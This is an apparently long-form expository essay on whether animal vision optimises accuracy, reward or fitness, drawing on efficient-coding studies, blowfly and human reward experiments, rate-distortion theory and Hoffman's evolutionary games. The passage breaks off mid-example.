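# Animal vision as an optimisation target: survival, task accuracy and the training of artificial agents

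## What it means to say that vision optimises something

Scientists who model vision usually begin by choosing an objective function, a quantity they assume the visual system maximises within its constraints. Most choose some form of accuracy, such as the amount of information the eye passes to the brain or the share of pictures in which an observer names the object correctly. But natural selection preserved the eyes and brains of animals that survived and bred in a particular way of life, and seeing accurately mattered only as far as it helped them do so.

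It is unclear whether survival is the better objective for a model of perception, and whether anyone could specify it well enough to use. Survival and accuracy often favour the same perception, since an animal that misjudges distances will sooner or later miss a branch. Where they differ, a model built on accuracy will predict the wrong perception, so experiments can help decide between them. The choice also matters to engineers, who often train artificial agents with signals that capture only part of what they want, leaving those agents somewhat like an animal whose objective nobody has written down.

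### Three meanings of "objective"

Three different things go by the name of objective, and arguments about vision slide easily from one to another.

In one sense, the objective of vision is what selection favoured in the past. Some ancestors of today's animals left more offspring than their neighbours because of how they saw, and the objective is whatever about their vision caused this. This is a historical fact, but no record of it exists.

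Another is what a modeller assumes in order to explain a visual system. Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, sets out how such an explanation works. The modeller postulates an objective, picks out the features of the system that bear on it, calculates which values of those features would serve the objective best, and compares the answer with the real animal. For a single nerve cell the calculation is

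θ* = argmax ⟨U(θ; r, s)⟩

where s is the stimulus, r the cell's response, θ the cell's adjustable properties (the patch of the image to which it responds, for example), and U the utility function, which scores how well the cell does. The angle brackets mean an average over the stimuli and responses that occur in the animal's life, and θ* is the set of properties with the highest average score. Modellers often write U as a benefit minus λC, where C is a cost such as energy and λ sets how heavily it weighs.

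Młynarski reviews a case in which the prediction matched the data for retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. If these cells transmit information efficiently, those that receive dim, noisy light should have a broad, shallow surround to average out the noise, and those that receive bright light should have a sharp one. Recordings from thousands of ganglion cells showed this difference between the dim lower part of the visual field and the bright upper part, with a rapid change at the horizon. The match is evidence that efficient transmission mattered in the evolution of the retina, but it is not proof, because a different objective might predict the same gradient.

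The last use of the word comes from machine learning, where a person writes the objective as a formula. A network that classifies photographs gets a higher score for better labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's connections to raise that score. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time.

Networks trained to classify natural images develop patterns of internal activity that resemble those in sensory brain areas. This resemblance is not enough to show that the brain evolved to classify images. That conclusion also assumes that the network's training score is a good hypothesis about the brain, and that the hypothesis is true of the pressures that acted on the animal's ancestors. Either assumption could be false despite the resemblance.

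### The main candidates

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory neurons transmit as much information about the stimulus as their limited energy allows, a view now called efficient coding. The basic theory leaves out how the animal uses that information. Młynarski contrasts it with an approach that starts from particular behaviours, such as detecting prey, and argues that the two are compatible because a cell that signals any useful feature must transmit some minimum number of bits. That is true, but it does not determine which bits are useful.

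David Marr, whose 1982 book still frames much of the field, held that human vision delivers "a true description of what is there", including the real shapes, positions and surfaces of things. Hoffman and Singh (2012) reject this view in *Computational evolutionary perception*, but they note that Marr described simpler animals differently. A housefly lands when the image in its eyes expands fast enough, and Marr doubted that it has any conception of a surface. He thought evolution had moved some lineages towards more objective descriptions, which take more brain tissue and time, because true descriptions allow more flexible behaviour. That remains a good argument for accuracy, since an animal with many things to do can use one correct account of a scene for all of them, unlike the fly's trigger, which is useful only for landing.

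The psychologist James Gibson held that the purpose of perception is action. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) summarises his view as perception serving action through affordances. These are the opportunities that surroundings offer a particular animal, such as a ledge wide enough to stand on or a gap it can squeeze through.

The image-classifying networks are trained to recognise objects, which is a narrower objective than any of these. A network succeeds when it names the object in the picture.

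The broadest candidate is survival in an ecological niche, meaning the conditions, resources, dangers and other organisms with which a species lives. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, call survival the ultimate objective of any neural circuit. They argue that efficient coding and image classification, though useful, cannot fully explain animal vision without it, but they admit that researchers lack good tools for modelling a niche. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) recommends the more manageable approach of judging each type of ganglion cell by what it contributes to one natural behaviour, such as locating prey during a hunt. An experimenter can specify an objective of this kind, and it is still ecological because it measures how well the animal does in its niche rather than how correct its perceptual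 reports are.

### Fitness, survival and reward

Selection favours fitness, an organism's expected reproductive success. Survival is only one contributor to fitness, so "survival" is a convenient but slightly inaccurate shorthand for it. Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, gives the usual definition: if p is the probability that an egg reaches adulthood and e is the number of offspring that the adult can expect, fitness is the product pe. An animal with a 50% chance of reaching adulthood and four expected offspring as an adult has a fitness of 2. A change that raised that chance to 90% but halved the expected offspring would lower fitness to 1.8, so selection would act against it.

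Male honeybees, called drones, have eyes specialised for finding a mate. Workers and queens see most sharply straight ahead, in the direction of flowers and the nest entrance. According to *Spatial Vision and Visually Guided Behavior in Apidae*, a drone has twice as many facets in each eye as a worker, and the upper third of the eye forms an upward-looking zone of high resolution, where neighbouring facets point only 1 to 2 degrees apart instead of 2 to 4. *Sex and Caste-Specific Variation in Compound Eye Morphology of Five Honeybee Species* describes the drone's eye as specialised for detecting small moving objects against a bright sky. *Age-specific olfactory attraction between Western honey bee drones* reports that drones gather in the air by the thousand and find a queen by scent and then, at shorter range, by sight. The ten to twenty that mate with her die directly afterwards. Scoring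 a drone's vision by how long the drone lived would therefore give no credit to the sharpest part of its eye.

Even the expected number of offspring only approximates fitness. Sober imagines a population of four, in which two individuals always have two offspring each, while the other two both have one or both have three, with equal probability. Both types average two offspring, yet the steady type makes up about 53% of the next generation on average. This is because the erratic type's extra offspring in a good year also enlarge the total population, so its share rises less in good years than it falls in bad ones. In other cases, the effect of a trait appears only among grandchildren. A mother of ten daughters and a mother of five sons and five daughters have the same number of offspring, but which has done better depends on how those offspring breed.

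So modellers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that normally correlates with fitness. *Optimality Explanations* gives average energy intake as a typical example. But energy intake alone cannot determine whether a meal is worth a risk. In *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, McNamara, Houston and Collins propose reproductive value as a common measure. This is roughly what an animal in a given condition can still expect to contribute to later generations. Food and danger both change reproductive value, so they can be compared by their effects on it.

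Reward is the moment-to-moment signal from which an individual learns, such as a sweet taste. Selection can act on it only by favouring animals whose rewards lead them to behave well. Even in a simple program, reward can differ greatly from survival. The simulated animal built by Sokoloski and colleagues has the stated goal of surviving, but its reward in each frame is its satiety, on a scale from 0 to 100. If two agents both live for 1,000 frames, one with an average satiety of 90 and the other 10, the first collects nine times the reward. Neither reproduces, so biological fitness does not apply.

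### Unequal costs of error

The gap between accuracy and fitness is clearest when one mistake does more harm than another. Suppose a foraging animal hears 1,000 rustles in the leaves, of which 50 come from predators and the rest from the wind. It loses 100 units of fitness each time it stays put when there is a predator, and 1 unit, for the lost feeding time, each time it flees from the wind. It loses nothing when it decides correctly.

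An animal that ignores every rustle is right 950 times out of 1,000, but its 50 errors each carry a penalty of 100, for a total of 5,000. One that always flees is right only 50 times, but its 950 errors each carry a penalty of 1, so its total is 950, less than a fifth as much.

The best rule follows from comparing the two options for a single rustle. Let p be the probability, given everything the animal can sense, that this rustle is a predator. Staying costs 100p on average. Fleeing costs 1 × (1 − p), because flight is a waste only if there was no predator. Fleeing is cheaper when

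100p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/101

or a little under 1%. If the aim were to be right as often as possible, both errors would count equally, the comparison would become p > 1 − p, and the threshold would be 1/2. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to panic, pain and fever, and gets 1/100 for costs in the same proportion, because in that version the animal pays for its flight even when the predator is real. At that threshold 99 flights in 100 are false alarms, and Nesse regards them as the normal output of a well-regulated defence.

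Now suppose the animal can tell loud rustles from soft ones. Predators make 46 of the 200 loud rustles and only 4 of the 800 soft ones. A loud rustle then has a 23% chance of coming from a predator, and a soft one has a 0.5% chance, so the rule is to flee from loud rustles and ignore soft ones.

| Policy | Predators missed | Needless flights | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every rustle | 50 | 0 | 95% | 5,000 |
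| Flee every rustle | 0 | 950 | 5% | 950 |
| Flee only loud rustles | 4 | 154 | 84.2% | 554 |

Hearing the difference saves the animal 396 units but doesn't help an observer who only wants to be right, because both probabilities are below 1/2, so "wind" is the most accurate answer every time.

A defender of accuracy can fairly reply that both observers need a good estimate of p from their senses and differ only in what they do with it. Bayesian decision theory, the standard mathematical framework for perception as inference, makes that division explicit. As Hoffman and Singh describe it, the observer first works out how probable each interpretation of the image is, then applies a loss function, which specifies how bad each possible error would be. On a path beside a cliff, misjudging distance can be fatal on one side and harmless on the other, so the best single estimate leans away from the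 drop. On this account, the loss function biases the final estimate but not the probabilities behind it.

The answer works for an observer with enough capacity to estimate everything. A brain with limited capacity has to discard some distinctions, and the rustle example shows that the objective determines which ones it can discard without loss. Hoffman and Singh make the much stronger claim that selection generally eliminates true perception, which the false-alarm calculation does not establish.

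The consequences of an error also vary with the circumstances. *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* notes that the best response to a sound depends on the payoffs and on how common predators are, as well as on the sound itself. The payoffs depend on the animal's species and condition. In Hoffman and Singh's example, a steak is valuable to a hungry tiger but worthless to a cow or to a sated tiger looking for a mate. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, modelled animals that flee at the alarm calls of other species. When caller and listener were similarly vulnerable to predators, selection strongly favoured heeding the calls, even though they contained more errors in total, because they contained fewer of the more harmful kind. The model also showed that where predators are extremely common, an animal that flees from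 every sign of one will run down its energy reserves, and selection can favour staying to eat. An ecological objective for a visual system therefore has to specify the animal's condition too.

### Does evolution optimise anything?

All of this assumes that selection pushes visual systems towards the best available value of something. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticised this assumption in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Spandrels are the roughly triangular spaces formed where a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, the geometry of the dome made these spaces unavoidable, and artists filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were designed for them. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists routinely made the same mistake about traits. Some traits are by-products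 of selection on other traits, and some spread by chance. Chance also eliminates useful mutations. A new mutation with a selective advantage s has a probability of only about 2s of becoming established, so one with a 1% advantage is lost about 98 times in 100. Where several designs would work equally well, a species' history determines which one it has.

Gould and Lewontin objected more sharply to how adaptive explanations were tested. One researcher had put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice after, and found that the resident males grew less aggressive over time. He proposed that males guard their paternity while it is still at risk. Gould and Lewontin noted that the males might simply have recognised the dummy the second and third times. When another team repeated the work on eastern bluebirds and saw no such guarding,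 it proposed a new adaptive story that covered both results. Gould and Lewontin questioned the value of a theory "that cannot fail in careful study".

Vision science is open to the same charge. Humans and many other animals have a fovea, a small patch of retina with much sharper resolution than the rest. *Foveation* (2026) sorts the proposed reasons into five hypotheses: it saves the resources that seeing fine detail everywhere would require, it suits the animal's niche, it makes recognition more robust, it fits the inferences that particular tasks require, or it goes with active movement of the eyes and body. The five do not exclude one another, and the review calls the support for the first "converging but indirect". It is hard to think of a finding that would count against all five.

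A more basic difficulty is that selection can operate without improving anything. Lewontin imagined a species with limited food in which a mutation doubles the number of eggs each carrier lays. The mutation spreads, but no more young survive than before, and the population shrinks if predators learn to eat the now plentiful young. Selection has a quantity to maximise only when animals and their environment affect each other in fairly simple ways.

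Biologists who use optimality models, notably Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith, concede that a successful model does not show that selection always finds the best design, and their method does not depend on that claim. They specify which options were open to the animal, what limited it and what selection favoured, and derive the best option from those assumptions. They then test the assumptions by measurement. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) likewise argues that such models have a place in biology whether or not selection explains nearly everything.

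The reply is sound as far as it goes, but its force depends on what the modeller does after a model fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* separates the claim that selection is in fact the overwhelming cause of most traits from the advice to look for adaptations first. A modeller who holds the claim will treat each failed model as a reason to build another, as the bluebird researchers did, while one who only follows the advice can conclude that selection had little to do with the trait. The encyclopedia places Parker and Maynard Smith among those who hold the claim, and cites them for the argument that new mutations eventually remove genetic obstacles to the optimum. It also describes a stricter test, which very few studies of any trait have met. The test requires quantitative agreement with the optimality model and a comparison with a rival model that includes chance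 or developmental constraint.

Comparing species provides a weaker test, but one that a hypothesis can still fail. If the drone's sharp upward-looking zone exists because males hunt for mates by sight, then males and females should have more similar eyes in species that find mates largely by scent. This is true of the bumblebees and carpenter bees that rely heavily on chemical cues. In many fly species, the males' eyes have a specialised patch, nicknamed the love spot, that probably helps them chase females in flight. *Deep conservation complemented by novelty and innovation in the insect eye* reports that females of *Chalarus*, a genus of big-headed flies, have similar enlarged facets, which probably help them find the jumping young leafhoppers on which they lay their eggs. The specialisation goes with the task of tracking a small moving target rather than with being male. This is reasonable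 evidence about what selection favoured, but not about whether either sex's eyes are as good as they could be.

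## Blowfly and human vision: coding for accuracy or for reward

In a blowfly's eye, nerve cells called large monopolar cells signal contrast, which is how much brighter or darker a point is than the average of its surroundings. Contrast varies continuously, but the cell's voltage has a limited range and some noise, so the cells that receive the signal can distinguish only a limited number of responses. If two contrasts produce the same response, the rest of the brain cannot tell them apart.

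The cell's response curve, h(s), gives its response to each contrast s. Similar contrasts are easier to tell apart from the response where the curve is steep, because a small change in contrast changes the response more. The curve can only rise from the cell's lowest response to its highest, so making it steeper over one range of contrasts makes it flatter over another. Where it should be steep depends on what the cell is for, and two reasonable accounts of its purpose predict measurably different curves.

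### Fewest errors or least reward lost

Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, consider an animal that repeatedly chooses between two items, such as two flowers, and judges them only by a stimulus value s. The item with the higher s is always worth more. The animal might aim to choose wrongly as seldom as possible, in which case every wrong choice counts the same. Or it might aim to lose as little reward as possible. A wrong choice then costs the difference between the two items, because the animal still gets the lesser one. The quantities to minimise are

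errors: ∬ f(s₁) f(s₂) P(error | s₁, s₂) ds₁ ds₂

reward lost: ∬ f(s₁) f(s₂) P(error | s₁, s₂) |s₁ − s₂| ds₁ ds₂

where f(s) is the density of the stimulus, or how common each value is in the animal's surroundings. The best slopes for the response curve are

fewest errors: h′(s) ∝ f(s)

least reward lost: h′(s) ∝ f(s)^(2/3)

Schaffner and colleagues credit this way of posing the problem to economics, particularly a 2009 paper by Nick Netzer. In *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions*, Heng, Woodford and Polania (2020) reached the same power of 2/3 for a different sensor, a set of identical units that each respond only "high" or "low". This sensor's response curve has a different shape because the formula passes the result through a squared sine, but the reward objective again moves precision towards rarer values.

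A rough count shows where the exponent 2/3 comes from. If the response curve is a staircase of n steps, and the step at s has width w, two items both fall on that step with probability (fw)². The animal then has to guess, so it is wrong half the time. There are 1/w steps per unit of s, so the error rate near s is f²w/2. Two items on the same step differ by w/3 on average, so the reward lost near s is f²w²/6. Since w = 1/(nh′), the total number of errors is proportional to ∫ f²/h′ and the total loss to ∫ f²/h′². For a curve of fixed height, minimising the errors makes the slope h′ proportional to f, and minimising the loss makes it proportional to f^(2/3). Wide steps matter more under the reward objective because they increase both the number of errors and the average reward lost per error.

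Suppose stimuli fall into two ranges of equal width, one eight times as common as the other. The accuracy code makes the cell's response curve eight times as steep over the common range as over the rare one, while the reward code makes it only four times as steep, because 8^(2/3) = 4.

| Code | Responses for the common range | Responses for the rare range | Wrong choices per 100,000 | Reward lost (accuracy code = 100) |
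|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 | 10 | 556 | 100 |
| Reward | 72 | 18 | 583 | 77 |

The reward code makes 5% more errors than the accuracy code but loses 23% less reward. The accuracy code's steps are eight times as wide in the rare range as elsewhere, so the few confusions there each lose a lot of reward.

A reward code sharpens vision for rare things, whatever their value. If low and high values are both rare, precision should improve at both ends, and if every value is equally common, the reward and accuracy codes are identical. Schaffner and colleagues also simulated a reward that peaks in the middle, as it might for the saltiness of food. The best code was slightly less precise at the peak than on either side of it. With the peak at 0.5, values of 0.48 and 0.52 gave the same reward, so there was little to gain by telling them apart.

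In this choice problem, the code that makes the fewest errors also transmits the most information, which is why people often treat the two aims as one. In other problems, the two aims can favour different codes. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, imagine a neuron that has to signal which of four exam answers is correct. One code always narrows the choice to two answers, which conveys 1 bit and gives the student a 50% chance of answering correctly. Another points to a single answer and is right 80% of the time, but conveys only 0.96 bits.

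### Six blowfly cells

In 1981 Simon Laughlin published what many consider the first demonstration of efficient coding in an animal. He measured brightness across woodland and lakeside scenes with a detector that scanned horizontally, as one facet of a turning fly's eye would, and calculated how often each contrast occurred. He then placed flies in front of a screen, changed the brightness of a light for 100 milliseconds at a time, and recorded from their large monopolar cells. The average response curve from six cells resembled the cumulative distribution of the contrasts, whose slope at each contrast is f, the probability density of that contrast.

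Schaffner and colleagues found that the reward curve fitted the same data better, and almost perfectly, although they did not tune the exponent to the recordings. They still call the result "anecdotal evidence". They had to assume that flies use contrast to choose among flowers and fruit, and that higher contrast means more food. The power of 2/3 also requires reward to rise linearly with contrast. Nobody has measured how contrast relates to a blowfly's fitness. The recordings also come from a single set of conditions, so they cannot show whether the cells would respond differently if that relation changed.

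Park and Pillow's newer analysis also favours the exponent of 2/3, but from a different starting point. They asked what penalty on errors in estimating contrast would make the measured curve optimal. If the penalty for an estimate ŝ of contrast s is |ŝ − s|^p, the best slope is f^(1/(1+p)). Values of p close to 0 give the information-maximising curve, and p = 1/2 gives f^(2/3). The curve for p = 1/2 fitted the recordings better than the information-maximising curve, which Park and Pillow say overturns a forty-year-old interpretation.

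This reuses Laughlin's six cells, so it is not an independent confirmation. Park and Pillow had also circulated their analysis in 2017, and Schaffner and colleagues cite it, so the exponent that suits these cells was known before anyone linked it to the fly's food. Park and Pillow's version doesn't involve food. With p = 1/2, an error four times as large counts only twice as much, and a fly that estimated contrast under that penalty would have the same response curve as one that maximised nectar. The six cells are evidence against the plain accuracy code, but we can't tell from them which objective replaced it. This is a good example of what Młynarski describes as a hard inverse problem, inferring past selection pressures from a system's present state.

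### The same stripes, paid two ways

Schaffner and colleagues worked with human volunteers, so they could set the relation between stimulus and reward themselves. Participants looked at a central cross while two striped patches appeared for 0.6 seconds, then chose the patch whose stripes were closer to a 45-degree diagonal. In the accuracy condition, a correct choice was worth 15 Swiss francs and a wrong one nothing. In the reward condition, the value of a choice depended on the angle of the chosen patch's stripes, rising from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical stripes to 46 francs for stripes at 45 degrees.

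The experimenters kept everything else as similar as they could. They adjusted the difficulty for each person, and median accuracy was 77% in both conditions. Median payoffs were 15.00 and 14.70 francs. The orientations came from the same distribution, which imitated natural scenes. By the formula they used, stripes close to horizontal or vertical were about 3.4 times as common as diagonals. The smallest difference a person can detect should therefore be 3.4 times as large for diagonals as for horizontals under an accuracy code, but only about 2.2 times as large under a reward code.

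In the first experiment, 25 people trained in both conditions on different days. In the reward condition, their choices improved more for diagonal stripes than for horizontal and vertical ones as training went on, but this did not happen in the accuracy condition. The estimated difference was 1.46 ± 0.65 percentage points per unit on the model's scale of diagonality. The main text of *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* gives a probability below 0.001 that the true effect is zero or runs the other way, but a table in its supplement gives 0.012, which is the value implied by the estimate and its uncertainty.

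Schaffner and colleagues also fitted a model that separates overall sensitivity from how sensitivity is spread across orientations. In the reward condition, the spread changed but overall sensitivity did not, which is evidence against a simple effect of practice. On their scale, an accuracy code has an exponent of 2 and a reward code has an exponent of 4/3, a difference of 0.67. By the end of training, the exponent was 0.38 lower in the reward condition than in the accuracy condition, a little over half the predicted difference.

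A change in choices might only mean that people had learned to decide differently about the same percept. To check this, the experimenters had participants rotate one patch until it matched another, both before and after training. Participants earned nothing extra for diagonal stripes in this task, and they did not know they would repeat it. Compared with the change after accuracy training, their settings after reward training became more consistent for diagonal stripes and less consistent for horizontal and vertical ones. A general improvement in eyesight would have made all the settings more consistent.

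The second experiment, with 61 people, tested where in the visual system the change occurs. The early visual areas contain maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places. Each person trained in only one condition, and only in the upper or the lower half of the screen, and then did the matching task in both halves. People who trained for reward showed the shift towards diagonals only in the half where they had trained, while people who trained for accuracy showed no such difference between the halves. This suggests that the change occurs at a stage that still represents location. But it could still come from attention, which people can direct to one part of the screen and which Schaffner and colleagues name as a possible mechanism.

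The evidence from the matching task is only moderately strong. Each of its main comparisons leaves about a 4% probability that the true effect is zero or has the opposite sign, and the final sample of 86 people excludes 26 others, mostly for moving their eyes too often or failing the easiest trials. Still, three different predictions about the direction of the change were correct, and a general improvement in vision would not have produced those results.

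### Can a later stage make up for the loss?

In the rustle example, a defender of accuracy could argue that a later decision stage accounts for the payoffs. To test whether that works when capacity is limited, Schaffner and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on the stripe task. In each network, an encoder compressed the images into a code, and a decision stage used that code to choose a patch. Training reduced the sum of the expected reward loss and a penalty on the information passing through the encoder.

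Networks trained for reward encoded diagonals more precisely, and horizontals and verticals less precisely, than networks trained for accuracy. The experimenters then took a network trained for accuracy, froze its encoder, and retrained only the decision stage for reward. It still lost more reward than a network trained for reward from the start, however large they made the decision stage. The difference disappeared when they let the encoder change too. They had matched the networks for the share of correct choices, so the extra loss came from which errors the network made.

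Later stages cannot recover a distinction that the encoder has discarded, so a reward code would be useful to a brain with limited capacity. This does not show that brains use one.

Schaffner and colleagues reanalysed brain scans that Castegnetti and colleagues had published. Volunteers imagined that they had crash-landed on a desert island and looked at objects while thinking about using them either to light a fire or to anchor a boat. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor because it floats. The original study had found activity patterns in the front of the brain that reflected an object's usefulness for the current goal. The reanalysis also found such patterns in visual areas, including one involved in recognising objects and two early areas, V2 and V3. Goals therefore affect activity in early vision, but the scans provide no evidence about the exponent of 2/3,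 and Schaffner and colleagues stress that these areas may keep ordinary information about an object's features alongside its usefulness.

### People who ignored the payment rule

An earlier experiment from the same research group had a different result. Heng and colleagues showed people two clouds of dots for a fifth of a second and asked which had more. On two days they paid 15 francs for a correct answer, and on two other days a franc for every dot in the chosen cloud, with one trial picked at random for payment. Small clouds were more common than large ones, so the accuracy and reward codes would again produce different patterns of error. Seven people did about 2,400 trials each, and six more did a similar experiment in which they collected points.

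Participants' choices matched neither code and did not change with the payment rule. A simpler procedure called decision by sampling described nearly everyone better under both rules. In this model, each processing unit compares the cloud with one remembered example and responds "high" if the cloud is larger, and the number of "high" responses serves as the estimate. Because the remembered examples come from recent experience, the procedure adjusts to the sizes that have been common lately without needing detailed knowledge of their distribution. Heng and colleagues calculated that it performs almost as well as the best codes. People did adapt to the sizes on offer, though not to what those sizes were worth. A third experiment with a less lopsided distribution of sizes produced a different curve.

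This result deserves attention because, although the samples were small, each person contributed thousands of choices, and the payment rules differed in the same way as in the stripe experiments. The experiments showed an effect of reward for the orientation of stripes but not for the number of dots, which the brain must compute at a later stage. One might expect the reverse, since Heng and colleagues thought that maximising information was a reasonable assumption for early sensory processing and a more doubtful one for circuits closer to decisions. Decision by sampling may already have worked well enough that there was little reason to change.

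Mice did respond to reward. In *Rational inattention in mice*, Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022) trained seven mice to turn a wheel towards the more vertical of two striped patches for a sip of milkshake. The stimuli stayed the same under three reward schemes, each lasting 20 to 50 sessions. One gave a fixed amount, one gave more for patches closer to vertical, and one gave more for patches closer to horizontal. A wrong choice always earned nothing, so an error lost the mouse the whole reward, not just the difference between two rewards. Under each scheme, the mice redistributed their precision in the way that earned them more milkshake. This extends the finding to a second species. However, Rafael Polania co-wrote this study and the two human ones, so a test by an unconnected laboratory would be stronger evidence than another from the same group.

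### Learning within a lifetime

The volunteers and the mice changed how they used their existing visual systems in response to rewards of francs or milkshake. A few hundred laboratory trials could not have changed their genes. The title of the human study refers to fitness, but the experiments did not measure survival or offspring. Only the blowfly result bears directly on what evolution produced, and it depends on an assumed link between contrast and food.

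The two might be connected, because selection could favour a visual system that readjusts itself to current rewards. An animal would then inherit a rule for adjusting its code rather than a single fixed code. Schaffner and colleagues expect a permanent, structural code only where surroundings and goals remain stable for a long time, as they may for the blowfly. But some goals change within seconds. Młynarski and Hermundstad (2018), in *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference*, point out that the details that distinguish fur from grass are vital until an animal has spotted a predator, but nearly useless afterwards, when it needs to know the predator's position and speed.

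Much of the known adjustment of vision within a lifetime follows the statistics of the stimuli and needs no reward, as a code for accuracy would require. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) recounts how H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly, adapts to changes in light, contrast and speed. When the stimuli vary more, its response curve becomes shallower and covers a wider range, according to *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*. *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* found that when people stare at an unchanging pattern, their visual system shifts its precision towards whatever it is likely to see next.

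An accuracy code can also be useful to an animal whose goals the modeller does not know. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes a layered network that learned by efficient coding alone, without a task. From limited data it acquired features relevant to human behaviour, and the features that varied most in natural images tended to be those that stand out to human observers. However, *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) reports that learning a task makes neurons repeat more of one another's information, whereas Barlow expected efficient neurons to repeat less. Coding for accuracy therefore seems to be a good starting point that experience with particular rewards can modify, at least for some stimuli.

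### The cost of confusing two things

Contrast and orientation each vary along a single line, and the experiments assumed or imposed simple rewards along it. Animals also have to tell apart kinds of things, such as foods and predators, and the harm from confusing them can be almost any size. The mathematician Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory covers this general case. *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2017) applies it to the evolution of perception.

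They start with a list of N states of the environment and a cost d(x, x̂) for taking state x to be x̂, with no cost when the two are the same. The average of these costs over everything the animal meets is the distortion, D. The rate, r, is the amount of information in bits that the animal's percepts carry about the environment. The theory's central function, R(D), gives the lowest rate at which an animal could keep its average cost down to D. Perception uses energy as well, so the total cost is

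D + r/β

where a larger β means that the animal processes information more cheaply. Fitness falls as the total cost rises.

Suppose an animal meets four equally common kinds of berry, two edible and two poisonous. The penalty is 1 for confusing the two edible kinds or the two poisonous kinds with each other, and 100 for mistaking an edible berry for a poisonous one or the reverse. Let β be 1, so that each bit also carries a penalty of 1, and suppose the animal guesses whenever it can't tell.

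| What the animal distinguishes | Bits | Average cost of errors | Total cost | Berries identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50.25 | 50.25 | 25% |
| Edible from poisonous | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| All four kinds | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

The first bit prevents almost all of the loss, and the second prevents too little to justify encoding it. If the animal were scored on the share of berries it identified correctly, the second bit would add twice as much to its score as the first.

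Marzen and DeDeo studied what happens as the environment becomes more complex, with more states to tell apart. They assigned random penalties for confusing one state with another and found two regimes, separated by the penalty for the least harmful confusion.

If an animal can tolerate an average penalty above that level, it is in the low-fidelity regime. Every state then has some harmless synonyms, which are other states that can be confused with it at little penalty. P is the share of all states that are harmless synonyms of a given one. When the number of states doubles, so does the number of synonyms, and P stays the same. The animal only needs to place each thing within the right group of synonyms, which takes at most log₂(1/P) bits however many states there are. For one typical distribution of penalties, keeping the average penalty to 1% of that from random guessing takes at most 6.6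 bits, and keeping it to 0.1% takes at most 10. Making the worst confusions far more harmful does not change this, as long as enough harmless ones remain.

An animal that tries to keep the average harm from its perceptual errors below that of the least harmful confusion is in the high-fidelity regime. It cannot rely on treating some states as interchangeable, so each doubling of the number of states adds a roughly constant amount to the information it needs, without limit. It can stay in this regime only if its processing becomes more efficient at a matching pace. Marzen and DeDeo argue that when the environment grows complex faster than that, evolution will keep animals close to the boundary between the regimes, just able to make the least important distinctions, which they call "poised perception".

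Their argument rests on mathematics and simulation, but it leads to predictions about real animals. Some harmless species gain protection by resembling toxic ones. If predators see no better than they need to, these mimics need to resemble a toxic species only about as closely as two toxic species resemble each other. Mimicry should therefore be less exact where there are many equally toxic species.

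The low-fidelity regime requires separate kinds of things to tell apart. For a continuous, normally distributed quantity with standard deviation σ, the required rate is ½ log₂(σ²/D), where D is the average squared error allowed. Doubling the spread of values while keeping D fixed always adds one bit. The saving that Marzen and DeDeo describe would therefore not apply to contrast in the blowfly's eye unless the fly also had to recognise what kind of thing it was looking at.

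Random penalties for mistaking one thing for another are enough for general results about large environments, but modelling one species requires its actual penalties. An animal that distinguishes 100 kinds of things has 9,900 such penalties, counting mistaking A for B separately from mistaking B for A.

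## Evolutionary games: whether selection for fitness favours accurate perception

A brain with limited capacity does best when it keeps the distinctions that affect fitness and drops the rest. The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues go much further. They think selection eliminates accurate perception altogether, so the space and objects people see probably resemble nothing in the outside world. They base this on evolutionary games, in which simple creatures compete for resources and the successful ones leave more copies of themselves.

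Perception is veridical when it preserves the structure of the world, for example by preserving the order of quantities from smaller to larger. Interface perception groups things by their payoff to the perceiver, regardless of their actual structure. It is named after the computer desktop interface, which is useful because it hides how data is arranged on the disk. Two files can appear in the same folder even though their contents are scattered across the disk.

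### The argument, and a frog that needs middling salt

Hoffman's first premise is that perception can evolve only through its effects on fitness, which his critics mostly accept. His second is that payoffs often don't rise steadily with the amount of a resource. An animal can die from too little water or salt, or from too much. Hoffman's group adds that steadily rising or falling functions make up a tiny share of all possible functions. That count is weak evidence, because most possible functions are wildly irregular, and there is no reason to think real payoffs are a random sample of them. The body's need to keep salt and water within limits is a much better reason to expect payoffs that peak in the middle.

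A perceiver with only a few percepts can then track either the quantity or the payoff, but not both. Creatures that track the payoff will collect more of it, so those that track the quantity should die out. Hoffman concludes that human perception is also an interface, because it came from the same process.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the conflict with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. The frog eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae tend to live in fresh water. Suppose pools come in 11 levels of salinity. From the freshest pool to the saltiest, the payoffs for eggs are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, an example taken from the paper. For food, suppose the payoff falls evenly from 20 to 0. The frog compares two pools of different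 salinity and chooses the one whose percept has the higher average payoff for its current goal. If neither percept is better, it chooses at random.

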